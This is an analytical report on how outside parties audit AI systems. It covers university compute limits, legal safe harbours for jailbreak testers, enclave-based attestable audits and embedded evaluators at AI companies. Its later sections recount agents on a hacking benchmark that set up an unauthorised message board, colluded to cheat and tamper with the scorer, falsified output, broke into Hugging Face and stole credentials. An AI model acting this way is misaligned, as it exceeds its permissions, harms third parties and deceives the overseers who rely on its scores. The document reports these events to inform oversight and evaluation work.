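Their finding that computing power rarely helped with manipulation or lies concerns only the size of the probe, so it could mislead here. In a security audit, most of the computing power goes into running or retraining the model under test, as in ExploitGym's long runs and TamperBench's repeated training. An auditor who has to limit such tests will tend to miss flaws and report a system as safer than it is.

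Universities are the auditors most likely to face this problem. The runs behind the probe study's published results took about 3,700 GPU-hours. The typical academic surveyed in *$100K or 100 Days* has access to four GPUs, which would have to run nonstop for 38 days to do the same work. Most of that time went into trying every combination of resources. Running a model's lie-detection transcripts through it again to record its hidden layers took at most 1.2 GPU-hours, and training a probe at one access level took less than half a minute on average.

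A university group can therefore do some white-box work on open models if it has the right equipment. Llama and Qwen each needed two processors with 80 gigabytes of memory, and one set of Llama transcripts needed three. The most advanced closed models would probably need far more, and their developers would want to keep the weights on their own machines. A university auditing one of these models would then depend on the developer for both white-box access and processors.

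## Legal and technical protection for outside testers

A university group can test a commercial model without the company's invitation by using an ordinary customer account, but it then has no agreement to protect it. The company may close the account, sue the researchers for breaking its terms, or claim that they broke anti-hacking laws.

### The risks of testing without a contract

Account bans are the best-documented risk. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during research in the public interest. Without warning or explanation, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. The lost subscriptions soon cost the artist hundreds of dollars. Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which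 made it hard to start again.

The terms of service that customers accept when they open an account usually forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, so someone who ran AVISE's jailbreak test on a commercial model would probably be in breach of contract. The Oulu team had no account that a company could close, because it tested open-weight models.

Two American laws add to the risk:

- The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers access to a computer without authorisation or beyond what the owner has authorised. A company could argue that a jailbreak goes beyond a customer's authorisation, although it is unclear how the act applies to attacks on models.
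- Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works.

Companies can sue under both laws, and some violations are crimes. Security researchers have faced claims under the first law. The nearest AI example that Longpre and colleagues give comes from the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI. In its defence, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

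Since 2022, U.S. Department of Justice policy has been not to charge people for good-faith security research. But the policy defines this as work on a "security flaw or vulnerability", which may not include testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

Copyright law has changed little for AI testers. The U.S. Copyright Office considers exemptions from Section 1201 every three years, and in October 2024 it rejected one for research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). An official quoted in Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* said an exemption would not have fixed the harms the petitioners described. A copyright exemption would not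 stop a company from closing an account, for example. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* describes the ruling as partly favorable because the office also clarified that techniques used in such research do not violate Section 1201. The next round is under way, and the office expects the exemptions it renews to run from October 2027 to October 2030.

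Longpre and colleagues describe how these risks distort research. Some researchers choose milder attacks than the ones that worry them most, or share their findings only with close contacts. Much of the work concentrates on Meta's models, which researchers can download and attack without risking an account, and on OpenAI's, which are capable, widely used and available through an API. This account comes from informal conversations among people who went ahead with safety research, so it leaves out anyone the risks deterred completely.

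### What seven companies promised in 2024

Longpre and colleagues also compared the policies of seven AI companies in early 2024. The safe harbours in the table cover only legal action, not account bans.

| Company | Safe harbour | Explained why it blocked a request | Let users appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and academic research on model safety | No | Yes |
| Google | None | Partly | No |
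| Anthropic | Security research only | No | No |
| Inflection | None | Partly | Yes |
| Meta | Security research only | No | No |
| Midjourney | None | No | Yes |
| Cohere | None, but it allowed attacks if testers reported harmful results | No | No |

OpenAI added academic safety research after reading a draft of the proposal. Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith, so their promises offered little security to anyone whose findings embarrassed the companies. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), the review found that none of the seven offered comprehensive protection.

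### What OpenAI and Anthropic say now

Anthropic still treats attacks on its models differently from attacks on its computers. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, excludes red teaming and adversarial testing of models. The May 2026 rules of its bug bounty, which pays people who report flaws, exclude jailbreaks, and Anthropic asks people to report those by email instead. In both documents, Anthropic promises not to sue people who follow the policy in good faith, but it remains the sole judge of whether they have done so. Anthropic therefore invites jailbreak testers to send in results without clearly promising them legal protection.

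In its bug bounty rules, Anthropic also asks researchers not to tell any third party about a flaw until it gives written permission. Someone who used FLARE-AI to send the same report to Anthropic and the CERT Coordination Center could break this rule. Anthropic does allow researchers to report similar flaws in other companies' products to those companies.

OpenAI went further in March 2026 by opening a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that are not conventional security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). It covers hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent and make it do something harmful or leak a user's data, if the attack works at least half the time. The librarian's penguin example would not qualify because it harms nobody.

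Jailbreaks are out of scope here too, except in occasional private campaigns on particular dangers. For its programme on biological risks, OpenAI selects the testers and has them sign a confidentiality agreement. These restrictions may be sensible when testing could produce instructions for making a pathogen, but they give OpenAI control over who tests and what they can publish.

"Out of scope" often means only that the company will not pay for a report, and it will not necessarily punish the researcher for the test. But a researcher whose test falls outside these programmes may still be bound by the ordinary terms of service, as in 2024.

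### The proposal for two safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues want companies to make two promises, because a researcher who is safe from lawsuits can still lose an account.

Under the legal safe harbour, the company would treat good-faith research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, bring no claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and waive any of its terms that forbid the research. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would take steps to make it known that the research was done in good faith. Under the technical safe harbour, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer a transparent appeal, and restore accounts it had suspended by mistake.

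In return, the researchers would have to test only the systems the policy covers, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across other people's data, they would have to stop, report it, and delete their copies.

One objection is that criminals would call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the legal protection depends on what people did, as judged afterwards, so anyone who misused a model or hid a flaw would lose it. Judging conduct afterwards works for lawsuits, but a company has to decide whether to suspend a suspicious account before it knows what the user will do with the answers.

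Under one version of the proposal, trusted universities and nonprofits would vet researchers, give them access through their own accounts, and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has already served as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. Under another version, researchers would register their plans in advance. If the company's filters then flagged an account, its staff could compare the activity with the plan, and an independent reviewer could hear an appeal. Either arrangement would give the company being tested less control over researchers' access, but researchers without a recognised institution could find it harder to take part.

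### HackerOne's framework

In January 2026, HackerOne published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that any organisation using its platform can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). It covers testing for a flaw, a vulnerability or an "unintended outcome", which is broader than the Justice Department's definition. Testers must avoid harming people and must use what they learn mainly to make the system or its users safer.

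According to HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, an adopter promises not to sue testers or report them, even if they bypass its technical protections. It also exempts them, on a limited basis, from terms that would interfere with their research. The protection may not extend to people who:

- withhold their findings until someone pays them;
- do unnecessary damage or copy sensitive data out of the system;
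- duplicate the AI system to build a competing product.

HackerOne's guidance addresses the weakness in Anthropic's and Meta's 2024 promises by advising that an organisation should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and should not withdraw protection retroactively. However, the statement contains no promise to keep accounts open and no appeals procedure, so it provides much more legal safe harbour than technical safe harbour.

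Adoption is hard to measure because HackerOne gives each adopter a badge on its programme page but does not appear to publish a list. Its launch announcement named Anthropic and General Motors as customers, not as adopters. Organisations have to opt in to the AI promise, whereas HackerOne's older promise for conventional security research is switched on by default for new programmes. The *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) by pwnkit, the maker of an AI hacking tool, found that only 171 of 590 programmes had the older promise in May 2026. It also found that 131 programmes banned automated testing and only two expressly allowed it, though these two figures are rough because pwnkit classified the policies by searching for keywords. Rules on automated testing matter to university groups, whose tools are mostly automated.

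### Why a company's promise goes only so far

Suppose a shop adopts the framework, and a researcher tricks the shop's AI assistant into offering a forbidden discount. The shop has given up its right to sue, but it rents the model from an AI developer that has made no such promise. The developer could still object that the test broke its terms, since the framework covers only systems that the adopter owns or controls.

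A company's promise to protect outside testers cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. The promise could still help in a case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, where authorisation is the central question, but it would be of little use if the crime did not depend on permission. For example, a researcher who deliberately makes an image generator produce illegal pictures may commit an offence even if the company asked for the test.

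Longpre and colleagues suggest that governments issue guidance, or pass a law where a firm guarantee is needed. Their proposal assumes American law, so a researcher in another country might need different protection.

### Why both sides have secrets

A safe harbour does not stop the company from reading the test, or the tester from leaking what the company reveals. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that outside evaluations need to protect both parties' secrets, and that existing arrangements mostly protect the developer's.

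They define the problem with sets. Let P<sub>M</sub> be the information that the model's owner wants to hide, and R<sub>E</sub> the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. P<sub>E</sub> and R<sub>M</sub> are the same with the roles reversed. There is a mutual privacy problem if

P<sub>M</sub> ∩ R<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅ and P<sub>E</sub> ∩ R<sub>M</sub> ≠ ∅

Each side needs something that the other wants to hide. An evaluator may need a model's weights to look for a backdoor, but a leak could give away a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train. The owner may want to watch the evaluator's queries to make sure they stay within the agreed limits, but would then see the test questions.

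A developer that has the test questions can train on them, either deliberately or by accident when they end up in a large training dataset. The score then rises even if the model has not become better at the underlying task. A test of hacking or weapons knowledge may also contain dangerous information.

Knowing how a test works can be enough to cheat on it. Volkswagen's cars contained software that recognised an emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and changed how the emission controls worked. An AI company would not need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when evaluators are testing its model and controls the system that answers them.

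Evaluators usually access a closed model through the company's own servers, where the company could record everything. Some companies offer not to keep the data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. For that reason, the creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set.

Bucknall and colleagues consider two objections to secret testing. The first is that secret tests are hard to check, so the public cannot tell whether an evaluator did good work. They suggest that an independent body could accredit evaluators, and that only the more sensitive tests need to stay secret. The second is that developers can help evaluators who share their plans. After METR's predecessor tested one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the team find more if it had known their approach.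 Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more access and information, even if the evaluators then spend time rediscovering what the company already knows.

CyberGym's tasks are public, so other researchers can inspect and rerun them, but developers can train on them too. A university can prevent this by keeping its test secret, but secrecy also makes its work harder for other researchers to check.

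### How an Attestable Audit works

Bucknall and colleagues suggest protecting both sides with a neutral intermediary, cryptography, or secure hardware. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a working example of the hardware approach, built at the University of Cambridge.

It relies on a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a sealed area inside a computer. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the computer's owner should be unable to read it or interfere with the programs inside. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software the enclave started with.

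The method also uses hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing even one of a model's weights would change its hash completely. People can therefore check that two files are identical by comparing their hashes, without seeing either file.

An audit goes through these steps:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test's code and questions.
2. The enclave starts from software that anyone can inspect, and creates a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a file, but only the enclave has the secret key that opens it.
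3. The hardware signs a statement containing the public key and measurements of the software. The developer and the auditor check the signature and compare the measurements with those of the approved software.
4. The developer encrypts the model and sends it in. The auditor does the same with the test. Neither can read the other's file.
5. The enclave decrypts both files and runs the test in a sandbox, which keeps malicious code in either file from altering the process.
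6. The test produces a single overall result. The hardware signs a statement that ties this result to the hashes of the model and the test, and the enclave publishes it in a public log before shutting down.

After the audit, the protocol also lets a company run the model for its customers in another enclave, which compares the model's hash with the one in the log and stops if they do not match. Each answer then comes with a signed statement that it came from the audited model.

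### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, in an enclave on Amazon's cloud, where they had to compress it to fit the available memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge; XSum, which asks for summaries of news articles; and ToxicChat, which includes attempts to provoke offensive replies. For comparison, they ran the compressed model on the same number of processor cores without an enclave, and the uncompressed model on a graphics processor.

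| | Enclave | No enclave | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to XSum's reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave itself hardly changed the results. The 1.2-point gap on MMLU could easily be chance with 500 questions. The larger gap from the graphics processor's results comes mainly from compressing the model and limiting how much text it could handle at once.

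Cost is a more serious obstacle. Schnabl and colleagues put it at 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but that figure is for ordinary processors without an enclave. The enclave multiplies the cost by another 2.2, so at their prices the full difference is about 48 times. At the enclave's speed, 100,000 tokens take 15 hours. This speed is tolerable for short multiple-choice answers but far too slow for long tasks like those in ExploitGym.

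Some graphics processors can also run enclaves, and Schnabl and colleagues expect this to cut the overhead to as little as fivefold. As of 2025, though, such an enclave could not span the multiple processors that the largest models need.

### What a signed result leaves open

The signature proves that a particular test gave a particular result, but not that the test was good. If AVISE's fixed-script test had run in an enclave, the hardware would have signed the judge's inflated failure rate. The Oulu team found the judge's errors because it had the full conversations. An outsider who receives only a signed total can't find such errors, and also lacks the task-by-task results needed to compare two models properly. The method suits fixed benchmarks much better than a red team's improvised attacks.

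The signature also does not show which model customers use. If the company serves them from ordinary computers, it can submit one model for audit and deploy another. Customers are protected only if the deployed model also runs in an enclave and somebody checks the signed statements.

The protocol lets a company audit a compressed model and deploy the full one, with a signed statement that the compressed model was made from the full one. This proves where the compressed model came from, but not that the two behave alike. An auditor would need to test whether compression had changed the model's refusals or its ability to hack.

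Finally, everyone has to trust the hardware. In the prototype, Amazon both supplied the enclave technology and ran the cloud. Schnabl and colleagues cite several successful attacks on other enclave technologies, including BadRAM, which gives a processor false information about where its memory is. If an attacker breaks into an enclave, the weights and questions may leak, and a signed result may be false.

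Running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers would make a result harder to fake, because an attacker would have to compromise every system to make the results agree. But it would also put the model and the test on more systems, and a flaw in any one of them could expose both.

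## How audits inside AI companies are arranged

An enclave can run a fixed test while keeping both sides' files secret, but auditors can't use one to interview engineers or find out why a safeguard failed. In 2026, AI companies began letting outside evaluators work in their offices, where they could investigate such questions. These embedded assessors learn many of a company's secrets, and their contract determines what they may do with them.

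Until recently, outsiders usually tested a model shortly before its release. For GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, outside teams assessed areas including hacking, deception and long unsupervised work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious damage inside the company long before its release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures and monitoring, which a test of the model alone does not examine.

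METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was an early attempt to examine AI companies more closely from the inside. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than evaluators had in earlier projects. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which AI systems run without the company's permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR also documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Two months after METR published these findings, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. By the end of September, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to bring evaluators inside their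 companies.

### The terms of one agreement

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed to a six-week pilot at OpenAI starting in early December 2026. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the terms, which cover the points any such contract has to settle.

OpenAI invited assessors voluntarily, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, so it could choose whom to invite and what to offer them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had already published four areas it wanted assessors to test and seven principles for their work. Transluce will study whether OpenAI's own tests catch models that deceive or manipulate people, or that exploit flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. The pilot does not cover whether a thief could steal the models' weights.

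Transluce can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. It can also see selected internal tests, many records of earlier runs, and OpenAI's written arguments that its systems are safe enough. Transluce may run some of its own tests. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further requests, and Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

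Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI provides the computing, devices and desks. METR, which is funded by donations, raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. An unpaid assessor has less reason to please the company, but it still needs the company's goodwill to get access again.

Confidentiality affects who can take part. OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team, and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Evaluators also have their own rules, and METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to public models, but METR believes they reached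 no sensitive information.

The contract must specify who controls the report. Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI receives the text before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

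Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, a restriction that goes further than redaction. If it found that such a model deceived testers far more often than released models do, it could tell OpenAI and the committee but not the public.

### Anthropic's arrangement and OpenAI's

Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment and workspace, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to Kanehiro Akinai (2026). This access is close to the first condition in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does. Its other evaluators, including Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, get less access and narrower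 rights to publish.

OpenAI announced its agreements a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Apollo's team will look for attempts by models to undermine their own or their successors' training and controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The table compares three of the arrangements.

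| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, since October 2026 | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Whether models try to subvert controls during training, testing and internal use | Whether OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
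| Access | Close to that of an employee | Scoped, with limits on talking to staff | A handful of models and selected records |
| Publication | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact | Apollo publishes and can explain the limits of its work | Transluce publishes, but not about internal-only models |

Anthropic and OpenAI have different powers over what their assessors publish. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. Anthropic can, however, require redactions. OpenAI's assessors also publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Its agreement with Transluce also gives it what amounts to a veto over results about internal-only models.

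A delay makes sense when the assessor finds a flaw in a safeguard that the company can fix. It is harder to justify when there is nothing to fix, for example if the assessor finds that the company has underestimated a risk.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but the actual terms disappointed several researchers, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx values interviews because employees can tell assessors what the assessors have missed. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any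 substantive conversation.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded assessments yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees not on the list. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it plans a broader assessment with OpenAI in early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and the choice of assessors but concludes that they do not fulfil Altman's promise.

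Narrower work can still produce useful findings. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered several new vulnerabilities. The exercises were closer to security audits than most of the work in the new agreements, and a clear target probably made them easier to complete in three weeks.

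### What Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment

METR's first big publication under the Anthropic arrangement assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research.

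Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and used it on most of METR's strongest evidence. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other AI companies move faster. In return, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether any findings depended significantly on it. METR therefore included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

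Readers of the assessment can see what METR concluded and roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but they cannot check most of the reasoning. Checking it matters because another expert with the same documents might have reached a different conclusion. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain what to make of it.

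A financial auditor can keep a client's records confidential and publish a short opinion because accountants have detailed rules for reaching one. AI evaluators have no such rules. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. She therefore considers talk of "verifying" and "auditing" premature, and argues that companies should make the evidence itself public so that researchers can develop such methods.

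Anthropic's argument for the redactions is reasonable, since helping competitors move faster could increase the risk METR was studying. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and readers cannot tell how much each motive counted. The lack of a veto is still valuable, because METR was able to publicly dispute part of Anthropic's August risk report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

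### The break-in at Hugging Face

Under the agreement for investigating the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tightly limited what the investigators could study but removed little from their report.

In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, the Berkeley-led hacking benchmark. Each agent had its own sandbox and was supposed to work alone. On July 8, one agent concluded that its task could not be solved legitimately and set up an unauthorised message board. More than 50 agents posted there within a few hours, and they quickly found a way to cheat on any of the benchmark's tasks.

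Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary of their report that between July 7 and 13, about 1,200 agents used the board to help each other cheat, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that grew out of this effort. The agents' most common reason for joining was to find out how ExploitGym's scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

ExploitGym's published rules require an agent to obtain the secret flag through the flaw it was given. Agents that had read the paper believed the scorer would fail them if they had plainly cheated, but in OpenAI's runs this belief was mistaken. A rule meant to keep scores valid therefore gave the agents a reason to go further than they needed to.

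The Decoder reports that Hugging Face traced about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible at least a week after the first signs of trouble, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI later found that the agents had also compromised credentials on four other platforms.

The investigators found that agents put a lot of effort into making their cheating look legitimate. Over 7% of the transcripts contained deliberately falsified output, although the cases the investigators saw were crude tests that were easy to notice. The deception was mostly aimed at the automatic scorer, and the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part.

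An unreleased model, which the report calls the "highly-persistent internal model", was responsible for most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%.

### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, who worked under a contract with METR. They spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices and published their results on August 26, 2026, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

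OpenAI and the investigators agreed to limit the work to seven questions about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the Hugging Face attack. The work excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had spread, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. Wijk and colleagues give the dates in scope as June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the data came from the last seven days. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after July 13. The investigators could not examine either.

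For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the team received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI arranged conversations with staff. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the team back twice because the first data had gaps, as readers on the forum LessWrong pointed out, quoting the report. The team could not query the main model. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

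METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of tokens at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and OpenAI bore the cost. That is about 13 times the cost of running GPT-5.5 through all of ExploitGym once. METR used so many tokens because it had too little time to read the transcripts itself and relied heavily on AI models to read them.

The team mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, which was a problem because that model had taken part in the attack. In one case, the model that analysed a transcript failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the team had a second AI analyst check this work, it suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too worrying. The investigators found no outright lies and no specific evidence that either had understated the deception on purpose. But when the model analysing the evidence is closely related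 to the one under investigation, investigators need to check a good deal of the evidence by hand.

A month before the report came out, METR described what a thorough investigation of such an incident would require. The table compares these requirements, as The Decoder reported them, with what the team received.

| What METR wanted | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and recreate the behaviour | No access to the main model |
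| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from one week |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations that OpenAI arranged |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Earlier incidents in training were out of scope |
| An examination of the causes and of the planned remedies | Both were out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

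### Did the terms rule out a real investigation?

One LessWrong commenter objected that the team was too small and that OpenAI had excluded the most important questions, such as why the behaviour arose and whether it was part of a broader pattern. Another argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could shut the investigators out of the next incident if it disliked the results. This commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash, and suggested that the law should require it for serious incidents. A third thought METR should have withdrawn, or at least protested, when it emerged that the agents' planning had begun outside the period OpenAI had let it examine.

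The investigators state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. Greenblatt thanked the company and called its release of transcripts and raw reasoning an excellent precedent. He was also open about the exclusions.

METR's staff saw far more at Anthropic in October than at OpenAI in August, but could publish less of the evidence. This is possible because the scope of an investigation determines what investigators can look for, while redaction affects only what they have found. Comparing only the statements on redaction would therefore give the false impression that METR had been much freer at OpenAI.

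The August report is good evidence of what the agents did during one week, since it rests on over a thousand transcripts that the company could have withheld, but it is poor evidence of why they did it or whether it could happen again. OpenAI covered its own response in a separate report. The three investigators did not see that report before publication, and their agreement did not include checking its claims.

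The worry about future access is harder to assess because outsiders cannot tell from a report whether an investigator softened a sentence to keep the company's goodwill. A legal right to investigate would remove that motive. Without one, evaluators can best protect themselves by publishing the terms they work under, as these investigators did, and being willing to refuse worse terms.

Transluce's agreement is newer but not better in every respect. It bans publishing results about internal-only models. If the investigators had worked under it, most of their findings could have stayed secret, because an internal-only model accounted for about 95% of the activity.

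### What universities can do without an agreement

The publicly known arrangements for embedded assessors are all with nonprofits and companies, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has named a university among its assessors. Anthropic is also talking to Hugging Face and several organisations it has not identified. A university could be among those, or could have an unannounced agreement.

The terms would be a poor fit for many academics. A doctoral student who spent the six weeks of Transluce's pilot on an internal-only model would have no results to publish. Other researchers could not repeat work on models and records they are not allowed to see. A university department would also have to protect secrets about as well as METR, which devotes its staff and budget to little else.

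An individual academic could join an evaluator's team under contract, as Greenblatt did, if the company approved. A university group could also write a test and give it to an embedded assessor. Transluce can already run some of its own evaluations on OpenAI's models, and it might be able to run a university's test in the same way, although the agreement does not mention this. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Universities are well placed to supply the expertise and the tests.

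Academics can also investigate the causes that OpenAI put off limits. They cannot run its internal model, but they can give groups of open-weight agents impossible tasks and a way to communicate, and see when the agents start to cheat. They can change the instructions, the scoring rules or the training one at a time, which the August investigators had no chance to do. The results might not carry over to OpenAI's most capable models, but they would show which explanations are worth testing on those models.

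Some of the work concerns the universities' own tools. According to a LessWrong commenter, the August report estimated that 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. If the same is true of its tasks, the highest score possible without cheating is about 60% to 70%, and GPT-6 Cyber's 48.5% is much closer to the maximum than it looks. The commenter wanted to retire the benchmark, arguing that impossible tasks encourage agents to cheat. A less drastic remedy would be to find and remove the impossible tasks, which ExploitGym's designers could do without any company's permission.

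## Who runs and pays for audits, and who should

ExploitGym's designers can fix their benchmark without a company's permission, but they relied on three AI companies to test it. Most groups that examine AI systems depend on the developers for money, access to models or future work.

### The companies' part in ExploitGym

Sixteen people wrote the ExploitGym paper. Nine are academics, and seven work for Google, Anthropic or OpenAI. Those three companies made six of the seven models in the main comparison. According to Wang and colleagues, the academics developed the benchmark and the experimental methods, while the companies commented on the design, arranged access to their models and helped run some of the experiments. Anthropic collaborated on the runs of Claude Mythos Preview, the model that came first in that comparison.

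Without this help, the academics would have had much less to report, because the ordinary filters on GPT-5.5 blocked every attempt.

The companies could hardly have influenced individual scores, since an agent cannot succeed without obtaining the secret flag. Their comments on the design could have mattered more, for example by affecting the choice of software or the time limit. The team also had Claude Opus 4.6 write the triggering inputs for some of the flaws, and people then checked those inputs. This might have given the model an advantage, but it solved only 15 tasks. Google's model solved 12, and GLM-5.1, the only model from another company, came last with 4. Nothing here suggests favouritism, and other researchers can rerun the tasks on any model they can access.

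### How Arena became a company

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at Berkeley. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site ranks the models by these votes. The project became a company, LMArena, in 2025 and is now called Arena. It does not test security, but its history shows how a successful academic platform can acquire commercial interests.

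| Funding round | Raised | Valuation | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | $600 million | Andreessen Horowitz, UC Investments |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | Felicis, UC Investments |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | Lightspeed, Khosla Ventures |

The figures come from Bloomberg Law's *Group Behind Chatbot Arena Raises Funds for $600 Million Startup* (2025), SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) and IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). UC Investments manages the University of California's money, so the university system that includes Berkeley has a financial stake in Arena.

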